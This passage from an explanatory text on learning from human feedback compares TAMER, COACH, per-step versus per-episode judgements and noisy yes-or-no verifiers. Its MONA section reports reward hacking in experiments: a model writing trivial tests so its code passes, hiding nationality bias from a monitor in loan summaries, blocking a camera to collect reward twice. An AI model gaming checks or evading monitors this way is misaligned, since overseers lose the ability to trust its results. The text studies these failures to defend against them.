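If the trainer in the door example gives +1 to every step, TAMER still rates every action equally. But a slightly better judgement for the step through the door is now enough for the agent to choose it, because the agent no longer weighs that judgement against 100 future approvals. Learning is also simpler because predicting a judgement is ordinary supervised learning, and the learner doesn't have to assign credit back through a long episode.

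Knox and Stone point out that a reward model used in this simple way can encode a policy but not a general goal, so the trainer has to manage the agent's behaviour step by step. In the blocked-path test, none of the agents with discount factors below 0.9 found a new route, which is consistent with this limitation.

Choosing the best action in TAMER is easy when there are five buttons to compare, but hard when an action is a joint velocity that can take any value. In 2012, Vien and Ertel extended TAMER to continuous actions with an actor-critic algorithm called ACTAMER. An actor like the prosthesis controller's produces a velocity directly, without searching through the alternatives.

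A judgement of long-run value can also be more informative than good or bad. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) used labels that give the direction in which to change an action to raise its long-run value, such as "more to the left". The labels guided exploration and were not used as reward. In simulated billiards, with a reward only for pocketing a ball, 500 to 1,000 of these labels cut the number of training steps by about a third. Achieving the same speed-up with good-or-bad labels took five times as many. A previously trained agent produced the labels in this test, so they reflected long-run value, but a person's labels may not.

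### Approval as improvement on the usual

People may also judge an action by comparing it with what they have come to expect. The advantage does the same. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, therefore puts the person's judgement where the actor's update normally has the TD error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, h\, \nabla \ln \pi(A|S,\theta).$$

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes the human as replacing the critic. If the trainer gives +1 for the step through the door, that step becomes more likely. Under the first reading, the same +1 gave a correction of −99. Under the second, if the critic of an actor-critic learner already expects +1, the correction is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the learner changes nothing.

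A trainer's general leaning towards approval also does less systematic harm here. If the trainer adds the same amount to every judgement in a state, the extra corrections cancel on average, because $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a|s) = 0$, although they still add noise. A trainer who gives +1 to everything therefore teaches nothing on average.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, which introduced COACH, proves that the update converges to a local optimum if the judgements equal the advantage on average, or differ from it only by an amount that does not depend on the action. Such judgements change as the agent improves. For example, suppose three actions have long-run values of 1, 2 and 3. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about $2 - 1 = +1$. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one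 has an advantage of about $2 - 3 = -1$. A trainer can therefore praise a half-correct action early and criticise it later without contradiction. Praise for the best action also falls to 0 as the agent comes to choose it nearly every time, which is a possible explanation, besides fatigue, for the decline in positive feedback over time.

The researchers tested whether people judge this way by having online participants train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. In the first two episodes, it behaved badly (crossing the green cells), acceptably (taking a detour) or well (taking the shortest permitted path), depending on the group. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step of the third episode, which was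 identical in all groups.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise after bad behaviour and criticism otherwise. This is good evidence against the fixed scale of judgement that TAMER assumes, but weaker evidence that people report the advantage. When a dog that has always taken the detour takes it again, it does no better or worse than usual, so the advantage is 0, yet the participants who saw this gave the lowest ratings. Perhaps they were annoyed that the dog had not improved. The difference between the last two groups was not significant, so the experiment establishes that people judge a step by comparing it with something, but not exactly what that is.

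### COACH and TAMER on a robot

The same researchers trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to perform five behaviours around a pink ball and a cylinder. The robot chose a movement every 33 ms, and a trainer gave it +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH learned each behaviour in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three, but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. In one of these, the robot had to move back and forth between the two objects, and TAMER forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder.

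The researchers constructed a case that shows the cause. They used many rapid rewards to teach TAMER to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. Suppose the rapid rewards had added up to 5 for staying and the model predicted 3 for driving. A single +1 then counts as evidence that staying is worth less than 5 and can pull the prediction for staying below 3, so the reward works as a punishment. In COACH, any positive judgement, however small, makes the action more likely.

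COACH also let the trainer choose how much of the past a judgement covered. A reward of +1 used an eligibility trace with a decay of 0.95 per step, which leaves about a fifth of an action's weight after one second. A reward of +4 used a decay of 0.9999, which leaves 97 per cent after ten seconds. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a single +4 to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER could not reward such a long sequence.

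The comparison favours COACH, but the only trainer was one of COACH's inventors and used the strategies it was designed for. A trainer who praised every correct action equally strongly might not have encountered TAMER's forgetting.

Later work also weakened the case for COACH. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applied the update to deep networks, with judgements of −1, 0 or 1. These give the direction of a correction but not its size, so a slight improvement and a great one count the same unless the trainer presses more often for the great one. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues considered trainers who report immediate reward, agreement with a target policy, or the advantage. COACH could end up with a suboptimal policy under all three, even the advantage, for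 which it was designed. The original proof guaranteed only a local optimum, so this result does not directly contradict it. The researchers proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three kinds of feedback. An algorithm that handles all three may be more useful in practice than settling what people mean by their judgements, since trainers may differ.

### Ignoring outcomes on purpose

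TAMER ignores later judgements because the trainer is supposed to have considered the future already. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use the same arrangement as a protection against reward hacking. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer judges how useful a step is likely to be for the rest of the task, and the agent maximises only the reward for that step:

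$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Later events don't change the credit for the step. The first move in a plan that works by deceiving a later check therefore gets no credit unless the overseer thinks that move is a good idea.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewarded the test-writing step when the code worked, and after about 500 training steps the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. A model trained with MONA, which does not pass the reward for the code back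 to the test-writing step, scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones.

In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on its summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct answer in 70 per cent of cases and nationality predicted it in all of them. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can score at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher because it learned to write more negative summaries for one nationality. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the performance of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement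 learning collapsed, while that of the MONA model did not change.

The third task was a grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera with a box and then collect the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA did not learn this trick, and when the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always used the trick, the agent unlearned it.

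Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained this way will miss good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. They doubt that it would have found the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at first. The agent can still do more than copy the overseer, however. If approval equals the return that an expert would go on to achieve after the step, the resulting policy is provably at least as good as the expert's, and if it equals the return of the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy too. When approval was poor, the grid agent often failed to complete the task unless the researchers let it look several steps ahead, and looking further ahead made the camera trick more likely.

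MONA also does not prevent some kinds of cheating. A model can still write code that merely recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, since this takes only one step. It can also learn to make a step sound better to the overseer than it is. Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training offers less protection than it seems to, because a model may learn to pursue longer plans anyway. MONA removes the reward for such plans but cannot guarantee that a model won't pursue them.

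Researchers also disagree about whether overseers should see outcomes. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing them simulated consequences, so that a flattering but useless answer no longer looks good. But when Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision that a fixed second model made from the summary, the agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Outcomes can expose a bad step that looks good, but they also let the agent earn approval through effects that the overseer does not understand. Which matters more depends on whether single steps or long plans pose the greater risk.

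None of these experiments used live human approval. Language models rated the steps in two of them, and in the grid world the approval came from the values of a policy known to behave well. The loan task also provides little evidence about the approval itself. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, the results hardly changed, apparently because the model already tended not to mention nationality. The protection in that task came from cutting the link to later reward. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

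### Which reading fits which task

For tasks that end at a goal, the evidence favours having people judge each step by its expected consequences and using a discount factor at or near 0. Knox and Stone recommend this for practical use, although in their results 0.7 was not measurably worse than 0. A discount factor of 0.9 was too high in the grid with separate episodes. For complex tasks where the program that measures the outcome is easy to cheat, MONA gives a further reason to ignore later reward, as long as the overseer can tell a good step from a bad one.

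Treating approval as ordinary reward suits continuing tasks in which the agent should keep doing what the trainer likes, such as holding an arm in position. It can also teach an agent where the goal is, which the other interpretations of approval do less readily, but so far the evidence for this comes from a 30-cell grid and a learner that could recalculate the value of every cell.

Reading a judgement as an advantage fits a trainer who teaches in stages and raises their standards as the agent improves. The dog experiment suggests that many people judge this way without instruction, but the evidence that COACH learns better from such judgements rests largely on one expert and one robot. Designers could instead tell trainers what "good" should mean. Knox and Stone doubt that this would work for every algorithm, because people may find it too unnatural to keep judging so carefully that the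 judgements around a loop never add up to a positive total.

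## Judging every step or judging the whole episode

Suppose an agent trains for 500 episodes of 100 steps. A person who judges each finished episode gives 500 verdicts, and one who judges every step gives 50,000. At three seconds per verdict, judging the episodes takes 25 minutes and judging the steps takes almost 42 hours.

A per-step judgement is more precise because it applies to the action that earned it, but it is only useful if the judge knows what a good step looks like. A per-episode judgement concerns the outcome, which is often easier to assess. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that folds clothes. A reward for each movement is hard to design, but anyone can check whether the clothes are folded. With a per-episode judgement, the critic and the eligibility traces then have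 to assign credit among the 100 actions.

Asking people for more judgements can also make those judgements worse. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, argue that people may refuse to judge every step because the task is tedious, or may lose patience and judge more harshly the more often they are asked. A live trainer can stay silent on most steps, as in the 2011 prosthesis experiment, but the learner then has to interpret the silence.

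### Frequent and rare rewards for a simulated arm

Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Like Rewards to Train a Reinforcement Learning Controller for Planar Arm Movement*, compared judging every step with judging the whole episode, using an actor-critic learner. They wanted a controller for functional electrical stimulation, which moves paralysed muscles with electric current. The simulated arm had a shoulder, an elbow and six muscles, three of them at half strength, and it slid across a table towards a target. Each reach was a two-second episode of 100 steps. It counted as a success if the hand was in the target zone at the end and had been there for at least 100 ms. The learner began with a policy that imitated a conventional controller, because it learned poorly from scratch.

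Judging thousands of attempts would have worn out a person, so the researchers used pseudo-human rewards, which a program computes.

| Reward | Given | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | at every step | a penalty for distance from the target and for muscle effort |
| Per-step pseudo-human | at every step in the target zone | 0.1 |
| Per-episode pseudo-human | at the last step | −2 to 2 in five levels, for staying on target and not overshooting |

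The researchers trained ten controllers with each type of reward for 500 episodes and compared success over the last 100. Success was higher with a reward at every step than with one reward per episode (p = 0.0017). The per-episode reward alone was not significantly better than the automatic reward, but the two together were (p = 0.0417). This combination did not differ significantly from the per-step reward in success, although the per-step controllers reached the target faster.

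Results with the rare reward were much better after longer training. After 4,000 episodes, controllers trained with the combination succeeded in 94.0 per cent of reaches, compared with 69.6 per cent for those trained with the automatic reward alone. They also settled on the target sooner, after 0.96 seconds instead of 1.19.

These rewards differed in content as well as in frequency. The per-episode reward measured almost exactly what the researchers counted as success, while the automatic reward measured distance and effort. Much of the 24-percentage-point gain may therefore come from a better measure of the task. It is also unclear whether the per-step condition included the automatic reward, since the paper's general formula adds the two. If it did, comparing it with the per-episode reward alone did not isolate the effect of frequency. The verdict at the end of the episode had five levels,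 rather than a plain yes or no. The same group tested rewards from real people in 2017.

The learner's design also weakened the effect of late rewards. It discounted future rewards with a time constant of 0.1. If that means seconds, the discount factor for a 20 ms step is 0.8, so a reward at the end of the reach keeps 11 per cent of its value ten steps earlier and about 0.001 per cent fifty steps earlier. The critic had eligibility traces, but the actor had none. The arm could therefore learn from the final reward to hold still at the target, but that reward had little influence on the movement that brought it there. A learner that discounted future rewards less might have narrowed the gap between frequent and rare rewards.

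In another experiment, Jagodnik and colleagues varied the spacing of the per-step reward on a single long reach. They fitted these curves to the results, where $x$ is the number of steps from one reward to the next:

$$\text{success} = 39.53 + 21.34\,x^{-1.618}, \qquad \text{improvement} = 11.12 + 30.42\,x^{-0.9315}.$$

Success is the percentage over all 500 episodes, and improvement is the rise in percentage points from the first 100 episodes to the last 100.

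| Steps between rewards | Success (fitted) | Improvement (fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 42 |
| 2 | 46 | 27 |
| 10 | 40 | 15 |
| 100 (one per episode) | 40 | 12 |

The results are only weak evidence that a judge who skips every other step loses most of the benefit, and that ten verdicts per episode are hardly better than one. The researchers did only one run for each spacing above two steps, and the fitted improvement is typically off by about 7 points, so the difference between 15 and 12 could easily be chance. More importantly, each reward stayed at 0.1 whatever the spacing. An arm that spent the whole episode in the target zone would have collected 10 with a reward at every step and 0.1 with one at the end, so the learner with rare rewards also received much weaker corrections. To isolate the effect of rarity, the researchers would have had to raise the reward in proportion to the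 spacing.

### Recovering step rewards from episode scores

The standard actor-critic loop assigns the whole judgement to the last step and passes it back to earlier steps. A learner can instead estimate how much each step contributed. Efroni and colleagues assume that the score at the end of an episode is the sum of hidden step rewards, plus noise. Suppose a robot grips a cup and then carries it. If a careful grip followed by a careful carry scores 2, and a careful grip followed by a hasty carry scores 1, then the careful carry is worth 1 more than the hasty one, although nobody judged the carrying separately.

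With many episodes this becomes a least-squares problem:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_k \left(d_k^\top r - V_k\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert r \rVert^2.$$

$V_k$ is the score of episode $k$, $d_k$ counts how often the agent took each action in each state during that episode, and $r$ is the list of unknown step rewards. The last term keeps the estimates stable while there are few episodes. In this term, $\lambda$ is a small constant, not the decay of a trace. The method cannot estimate separate rewards for two actions that always occur together, so the agent has to vary its behaviour.

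The researchers measured regret, the total reward lost over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, their best bound for a learner that sees only the total score grows as $SAH\sqrt{K}$, and it assumes that the learner already knows how actions change the state. A learner that sees the reward for each step can achieve $H\sqrt{SAK}$ without that knowledge. In a grid of 30 cells with four moves, the first bound is about 11 times the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both grow with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The algorithm that achieves the first bound is too slow to compute in general, and the practical version has a weaker guarantee. REINFORCE can use the total score directly, but Efroni and colleagues point out that the number of episodes it needs may then grow exponentially with episode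 length when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked the same question about a fixed set of recorded episodes. They also fit step rewards to episode totals, and they assume that the true reward is among the candidates. The error in the predicted value of a new policy is then at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/n},$$

up to constants and a logarithmic term, where $n$ is the number of episodes. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some state more often than the recorded policy did.

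This result is strong because $C$ concerns single steps. Suppose the recorded policy chose between two actions at random at each of 100 steps, and the new policy always takes the same one. If earlier choices don't affect which states the agent visits, each step the new policy takes is only twice as frequent as it was under the recorded policy, so $C$ is 2. The new policy's complete episode is $2^{100}$ times as frequent, so a guarantee based on whole episodes would be worthless.

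Episode totals suffice if the agent reaches the same state in many ways and leaves it in many ways, because each beginning then occurs with many endings. A fitted reward might be 1 too high for the grip and 1 too low for the carry and still get one episode's total right, but errors that cancel in one combination of beginning and ending show up in another. The argument depends on coverage, because it fails for states that the recorded policy rarely visited.

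Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". When a human supplies the rewards, those factors may decide which kind of feedback is practical. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated them for an actor-critic learner that works from recorded episodes. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return, the learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes with one score each, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With a reward for every step, the known lower limit is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For episodes of $H = 100$ steps, the difference can be a factor of 100.

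By the worst-case bounds, judging every step takes $H^3$ episodes with $H$ verdicts each, and judging whole episodes takes $H^4$ episodes with one verdict each. Both come to $H^4$ verdicts, so judging whole episodes might save the person no verdicts, while the agent would need $H$ times as many episodes. The two worst cases may be different tasks, so the bounds don't predict what happens in any particular task. They do show that the totals of 500 and 50,000 verdicts are for equally long training, which may not give equally good results.

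An agent that collects its own experience also needs more of it when it sees only the total reward for each episode. The algorithm in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) needs about $H$ times as many episodes as a comparable method with step rewards, provided that some fixed set of experience could cover all the policies it considers. Without such coverage, the gap can be much larger. In the paper's two-step example, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters if the agent sees only the total, but roughly with the square of that number if it sees both rewards.

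### When the final verdict is only yes or no

A yes-or-no verdict is rarely a sum of step rewards. Chatterji and colleagues therefore assume that each episode has a hidden quality $z$, a weighted sum of its features, and that the judge says yes with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A mediocre episode gets a yes about half the time, and better episodes get one more often. The researchers proved that an agent can learn from such labels, with regret that again grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Their general algorithm may be too slow to run, but a practical version exists under stronger assumptions.

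Under this model, the best action can depend on how the episode has gone so far, even if the present state is the same. Suppose the agent can finish safely, or take a gamble that raises or lowers the quality by 2 with equal probability. If the quality so far is −3, finishing safely gives a 5 per cent chance of a yes and the gamble gives 14 per cent. At +3, finishing safely gives 95 per cent and the gamble gives 86. If the actor and critic are given only the present state, the actor cannot choose correctly in both cases and the critic cannot predict the verdict. Adding a summary of the episode so far to the state solves both problems.

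Rare success is also a problem because a judge who nearly always says no provides little information with each answer. The bound reflects this through the factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ over the possible episodes. If every episode has a 50 per cent chance of a yes, $\sqrt{\kappa}$ is 2. If some episodes have only a 1 per cent chance, it is at least 10.

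Judging only the whole episode works worst when a single mistake spoils the attempt. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which the verdict is 1 only if every step succeeds. A learner that works from recorded episodes of $H$ steps may need more than $2^{H-2}$ episodes to come within 0.125 of the best success rate, or about 262,000 when $H$ is 20. Almost every episode gets a verdict of 0, which does not show which step went wrong. If each step offers two actions and only one is right, a single episode with a verdict on every step would be enough to identify the right action at each step.

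A compromise for such tasks is to have a person name the first step that went wrong in each failed episode, instead of just saying no. Each failure then corrects one step, so if the same action always has the same effect, the agent in this example would succeed after at most 20 failures. The judge still gives only one answer per episode, but has to recognise a bad step.

### Step and outcome labels in language models

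The same trade-off arises when a language model solves a mathematical problem in several written steps. Process supervision labels the steps, while outcome supervision labels only the final answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, compares process supervision to a teacher who points to the line where the reasoning went wrong. Outcome supervision doesn't identify which step caused the failure. It can also reward faulty reasoning, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.

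In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that outcome labels led to about as many correct final answers as step labels, with less labelling, but that correct reasoning required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels, which *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) says significantly outperformed outcome labels for mathematical reasoning. However, they compared reward models by how well each one picked the best of many finished solutions. Their result shows that step labels produce a better reward model, but it doesn't show that a model learns better when that reward model's scores are its reward during reinforcement learning.

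More recently, researchers have questioned the need for human step labels. Jia and colleagues point to methods that derive step scores from outcomes, and to Guo and colleagues (2025), who trained a model directly on outcomes. They suspect that any remaining gap between step and outcome supervision comes from the algorithms. They support this with proofs, which are less useful for language models than for robots. A robot can reach the same state in many ways, but a language model's state usually contains all the text so far. Two different beginnings then never lead to the same state, so coverage of single steps becomes as demanding as coverage of whole episodes.

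One way to derive step scores from outcomes is to restart the model from the middle of a solution. Suppose it finishes the solution eight times from just before a step and gets the right answer four times. From just after the step, it gets the right answer six times out of eight. The estimated advantage of the step is $6/8 - 4/8 = +0.25$. Eight attempts are too few in practice, since a difference this size could easily be chance. Jia and colleagues proved that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward. This is because a new policy's advantages over the old one add up, on average, to the difference between their returns.

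The success rates themselves lack this property. Jia and colleagues proved that using long-run values as step rewards can produce a worse policy, because adding them up counts the same future rewards more than once.

This method suits mathematics because a program can check the final answer. If only a person can recognise success, making eight new attempts after each of 100 steps would require 800 human verdicts per episode, or 400,000 for 500 episodes. That is eight times as many as judging every step directly.

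Step labels can teach the wrong behaviour even if each label seems sensible. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) derives a condition that step rewards must meet for language-model agents that act over several steps. The action with the highest total of present and later step rewards must always be one that gives the best chance of a good outcome. A judge who looks only at the latest result may praise a search that the agent has already tried without success. The agent may then keep repeating it, like the agent that circled instead of walking through the door. A per-episode verdict avoids this problem because it scores the outcome itself.

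### Between one verdict and a hundred

A judge can also label only some of the steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines supervision at intervals of $k$ steps, which ranges from a label on nearly every step to a label on the outcome alone. With an interval of 10, the 500 episodes from the start of this section would need 5,000 verdicts. The spacing experiment with the simulated arm tested this idea, and the result was not encouraging, though the small rewards may be the reason.

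A judgement of a whole segment covers every step in it. If a person judges each stretch of 10 steps when it ends, credit has to travel back at most nine steps, instead of the 99 needed when a 100-step episode is judged only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a trace decay of 0.8, an action nine steps back keeps about 12 per cent of its weight, while one 99 steps back keeps practically nothing. Learning from segment judgements therefore relies much less on the critic to assign credit to early actions.

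However, segments can be harder to judge than whole episodes. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier methods that cut episodes into segments to get more training examples, because segments make comparisons more ambiguous for the person judging them. In mountain car, someone who sees only the car rolling away from the goal to gain speed may well call that bad. Segments work best when the task has natural parts, such as gripping a cup and then carrying it, and a person can tell whether each part succeeded.

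Another option is to spread the single verdict over the steps. In a 100-step episode, the simplest rule gives each step a hundredth of the verdict. The total stays the same, so without discounting the best policy does too, and the actor no longer has to wait until the end of the episode for a reward. But useless steps receive as much credit as useful ones, and only averaging over many episodes separates them. If careful grips lead to success in 80 per cent of episodes and hasty ones in 30 per cent, careful grips will earn more on average, but so will any harmless habit that usually accompanies them. The least-squares method can separate the grip's effect from the habit's if the two sometimes occur apart.

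Liu and colleagues have a teacher watch complete episodes and score them from 0 to 10. A neural network then learns to assign a reward to every step so that episodes with higher scores have higher total rewards, and soft actor-critic learns from these step rewards. Because the method compares every scored episode with every other, 400 scores yield 79,800 pairs. Yes-or-no verdicts yield fewer useful pairs, because they don't rank two successes or two failures against each other. For example, 100 successes and 300 failures yield 30,000 useful pairs.

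The researchers tested the method on two simulated walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, and reported nearly optimal policies with less feedback than a method that compares pairs of segments. In one set of runs, they allowed at most 400 scores for a running robot that trained for 2,000 episodes of 300 steps. Judging every step would have taken 600,000 verdicts. In these tests, however, a program gave the scores by converting the true total reward to the scale from 0 to 10. The scores therefore reflected a sum of step rewards, which is the favourable case in the theory. A person who judges an episode by its worst moment, or only by how it ended, would give scores that are harder to divide among the steps.

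Spreading the judgement of an episode across its steps can also go wrong if the learner fits the step rewards once and then relies on them. Chen and colleagues proved that an agent that fits a reward model first and then uses it to explore can get stuck, because the wrong rewards keep it away from the episodes that would correct them. Their algorithm therefore fits rewards and values together and values uncertain options optimistically. Liu and colleagues keep asking for scores during training, choose new episodes that differ widely in predicted reward, and recalculate the rewards of stored experience after each update. The teacher can also change earlier scores.

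## Yes-or-no judgements and their errors

A yes-or-no judge can make two kinds of mistake: a false positive, which is a yes for a failed attempt, and a false negative, which is a no for a successful one. Suppose the agent truly succeeds in a share $p$ of its episodes, and the judge approves a share $a$ of the failures and rejects a share $b$ of the successes. With a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no, the mean reward is

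$$(1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

How much harm the errors do depends mainly on whether $a$ and $b$ stay the same whatever the agent does.

### Errors that do not depend on the behaviour

If $a$ and $b$ are constant and sum to less than 1, a policy with a higher true success rate always earns a higher mean reward. For example, if $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, policies that succeed in 60 and 50 per cent of episodes earn mean rewards of 0.52 and 0.45. The ranking is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. If $a$ and $b$ sum to exactly 1, the verdicts carry no information, and if they sum to more than 1, the agent learns to fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for verifiers, the programs or models that check a language model's answers.

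A smaller gap slows learning, because the number of episodes needed to tell two policies apart grows with the variance of the reward divided by the square of the gap. If the gap shrinks to 0.7 of its size and the variance stays about the same, the learner needs about twice as many episodes, and if it shrinks to 0.3, about eleven times as many.

The constant $a$ in the formula is harmless when the person judges once per episode, because the critic learns to predict it. When the person judges every step, the constant adds up, as it did for the agent that walked in circles. At a discount factor of 0.99, wrongly approving 5 per cent of useless steps gives an expected return of 5, more than a single reward of 1 for finishing.

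### Rare success makes false positives costly

Suppose an agent succeeds in 1 per cent of its episodes, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and never rejects a success. In 10,000 episodes, the judge approves all 100 successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures, so 83 per cent of the 595 positive labels are wrong. A judge who instead rejects 5 per cent of successes and never approves a failure gives 95 positive labels, all of them right.

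The next table shows how this changes as the agent improves. The last two columns give the number of episodes needed to detect a small difference between two policies, as a multiple of the number needed with a perfect judge.

| True success rate | Wrong positive labels ($a = 0.05$) | Episodes needed ($a = 0.05$, $b = 0$) | Episodes needed ($a = 0$, $b = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 6.3 times | 1.05 times |
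| 10% | 31% | 1.5 times | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 5% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

When the agent succeeds in 1 per cent of episodes, a judge who misses half of the successes only doubles the number of episodes needed. Early in training, it is therefore better for a judge to say no when in doubt. Once the agent succeeds half the time, a wrong yes and a wrong no do equal harm.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested how random errors in verdicts affected a language model learning to write Python programs. Software tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers then flipped the verdicts at random with fixed probabilities. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems. The results are averages of five runs.

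| $a$ | $b$ | $1-a-b$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when the error rates summed to less than 1, barely changed when they summed to 1, and lost nearly all its ability when they summed to 1.1. In the two conditions with the same value of 0.3, false positives reduced performance more than false negatives, but only by 1.4 points. When the model solves a problem 12.8 per cent of the time, a false-positive rate of 0.7 makes more than four in five positive labels wrong.

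Rad and colleagues argue that noise of this kind changes how fast the model learns but not how good it finally becomes. Their experiment could not confirm this because it ended after 1,410 training steps, when the models with noisy rewards were still behind. Their theory also has an exception in the many systems that penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Learning in these systems stops where the penalty balances the reward. Noise weakens the reward, so learning stops closer to the starting point, and more training does not help. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a study with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training. Random errors in that study lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

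Rad and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation, which has no critic. Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment by Lv and colleagues with PPO, which normally has one. One language model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent even though the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9 per cent. Another model collapsed when the rewards for only 30 per cent of the questions were reversed, whereas the formula predicts slower learning. The outcome must therefore depend on something besides the error rate that differs between models.

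If the designer knows the error rates, the learner can allow for them. Cai and colleagues replace each verdict $\tilde R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - a}{1-a-b},$$

which equals the true reward on average. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.2$, a yes counts as 1.27 and a no as −0.07. This restores the size of the signal but also enlarges the noise, so it works much like a larger step size and does not reduce the number of verdicts needed.

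Their second method needs only the false-negative rate, $b$. It weights an episode's contribution to the actor's correction by $b$ after a yes and by $b - 1$ after a no. The contributions from true successes cancel out on average, and true failures become less likely. A second verifier estimates $b$ by re-examining a random sample of the rejected answers, and a person could do the same. Suppose a judge accepts 100 of 1,000 episodes, and four successes turn up among 90 of the 900 rejected episodes when they are checked again. The judge has missed about 40 successes. If all 100 acceptances were right, the false-negative rate is about $40/140$, or 29 per cent.

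### Errors that the agent can cause

The formula may rank policies wrongly when the judge's errors depend on what the agent does. Suppose policy A succeeds in 60 per cent of episodes and the judge makes no errors on it. Policy B succeeds in 10 per cent, and the judge accepts all of its successes but also 80 per cent of its failures. A earns an average reward of 0.60 and B earns $0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.82$, so the agent learns B. The sum of $a$ and $b$ is less than 1 for each policy, but this only guarantees the right ranking if both policies have the same error rates.

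Testing the judge before training would barely reveal the problem. If the agent at first follows A in 99 of 100 episodes and B in one, the judge is wrong in only 0.7 per cent of episodes. A tired person who gets 20 per cent of all verdicts wrong at random would give A an average reward of $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.56$ and B an average of 0.26. The agent would therefore learn A, the better policy, even though this person makes almost 30 times as many mistakes as the first judge. A human judge can thus improve on a reward program, even if the human errs more often, when the agent cannot easily find the human's mistakes.

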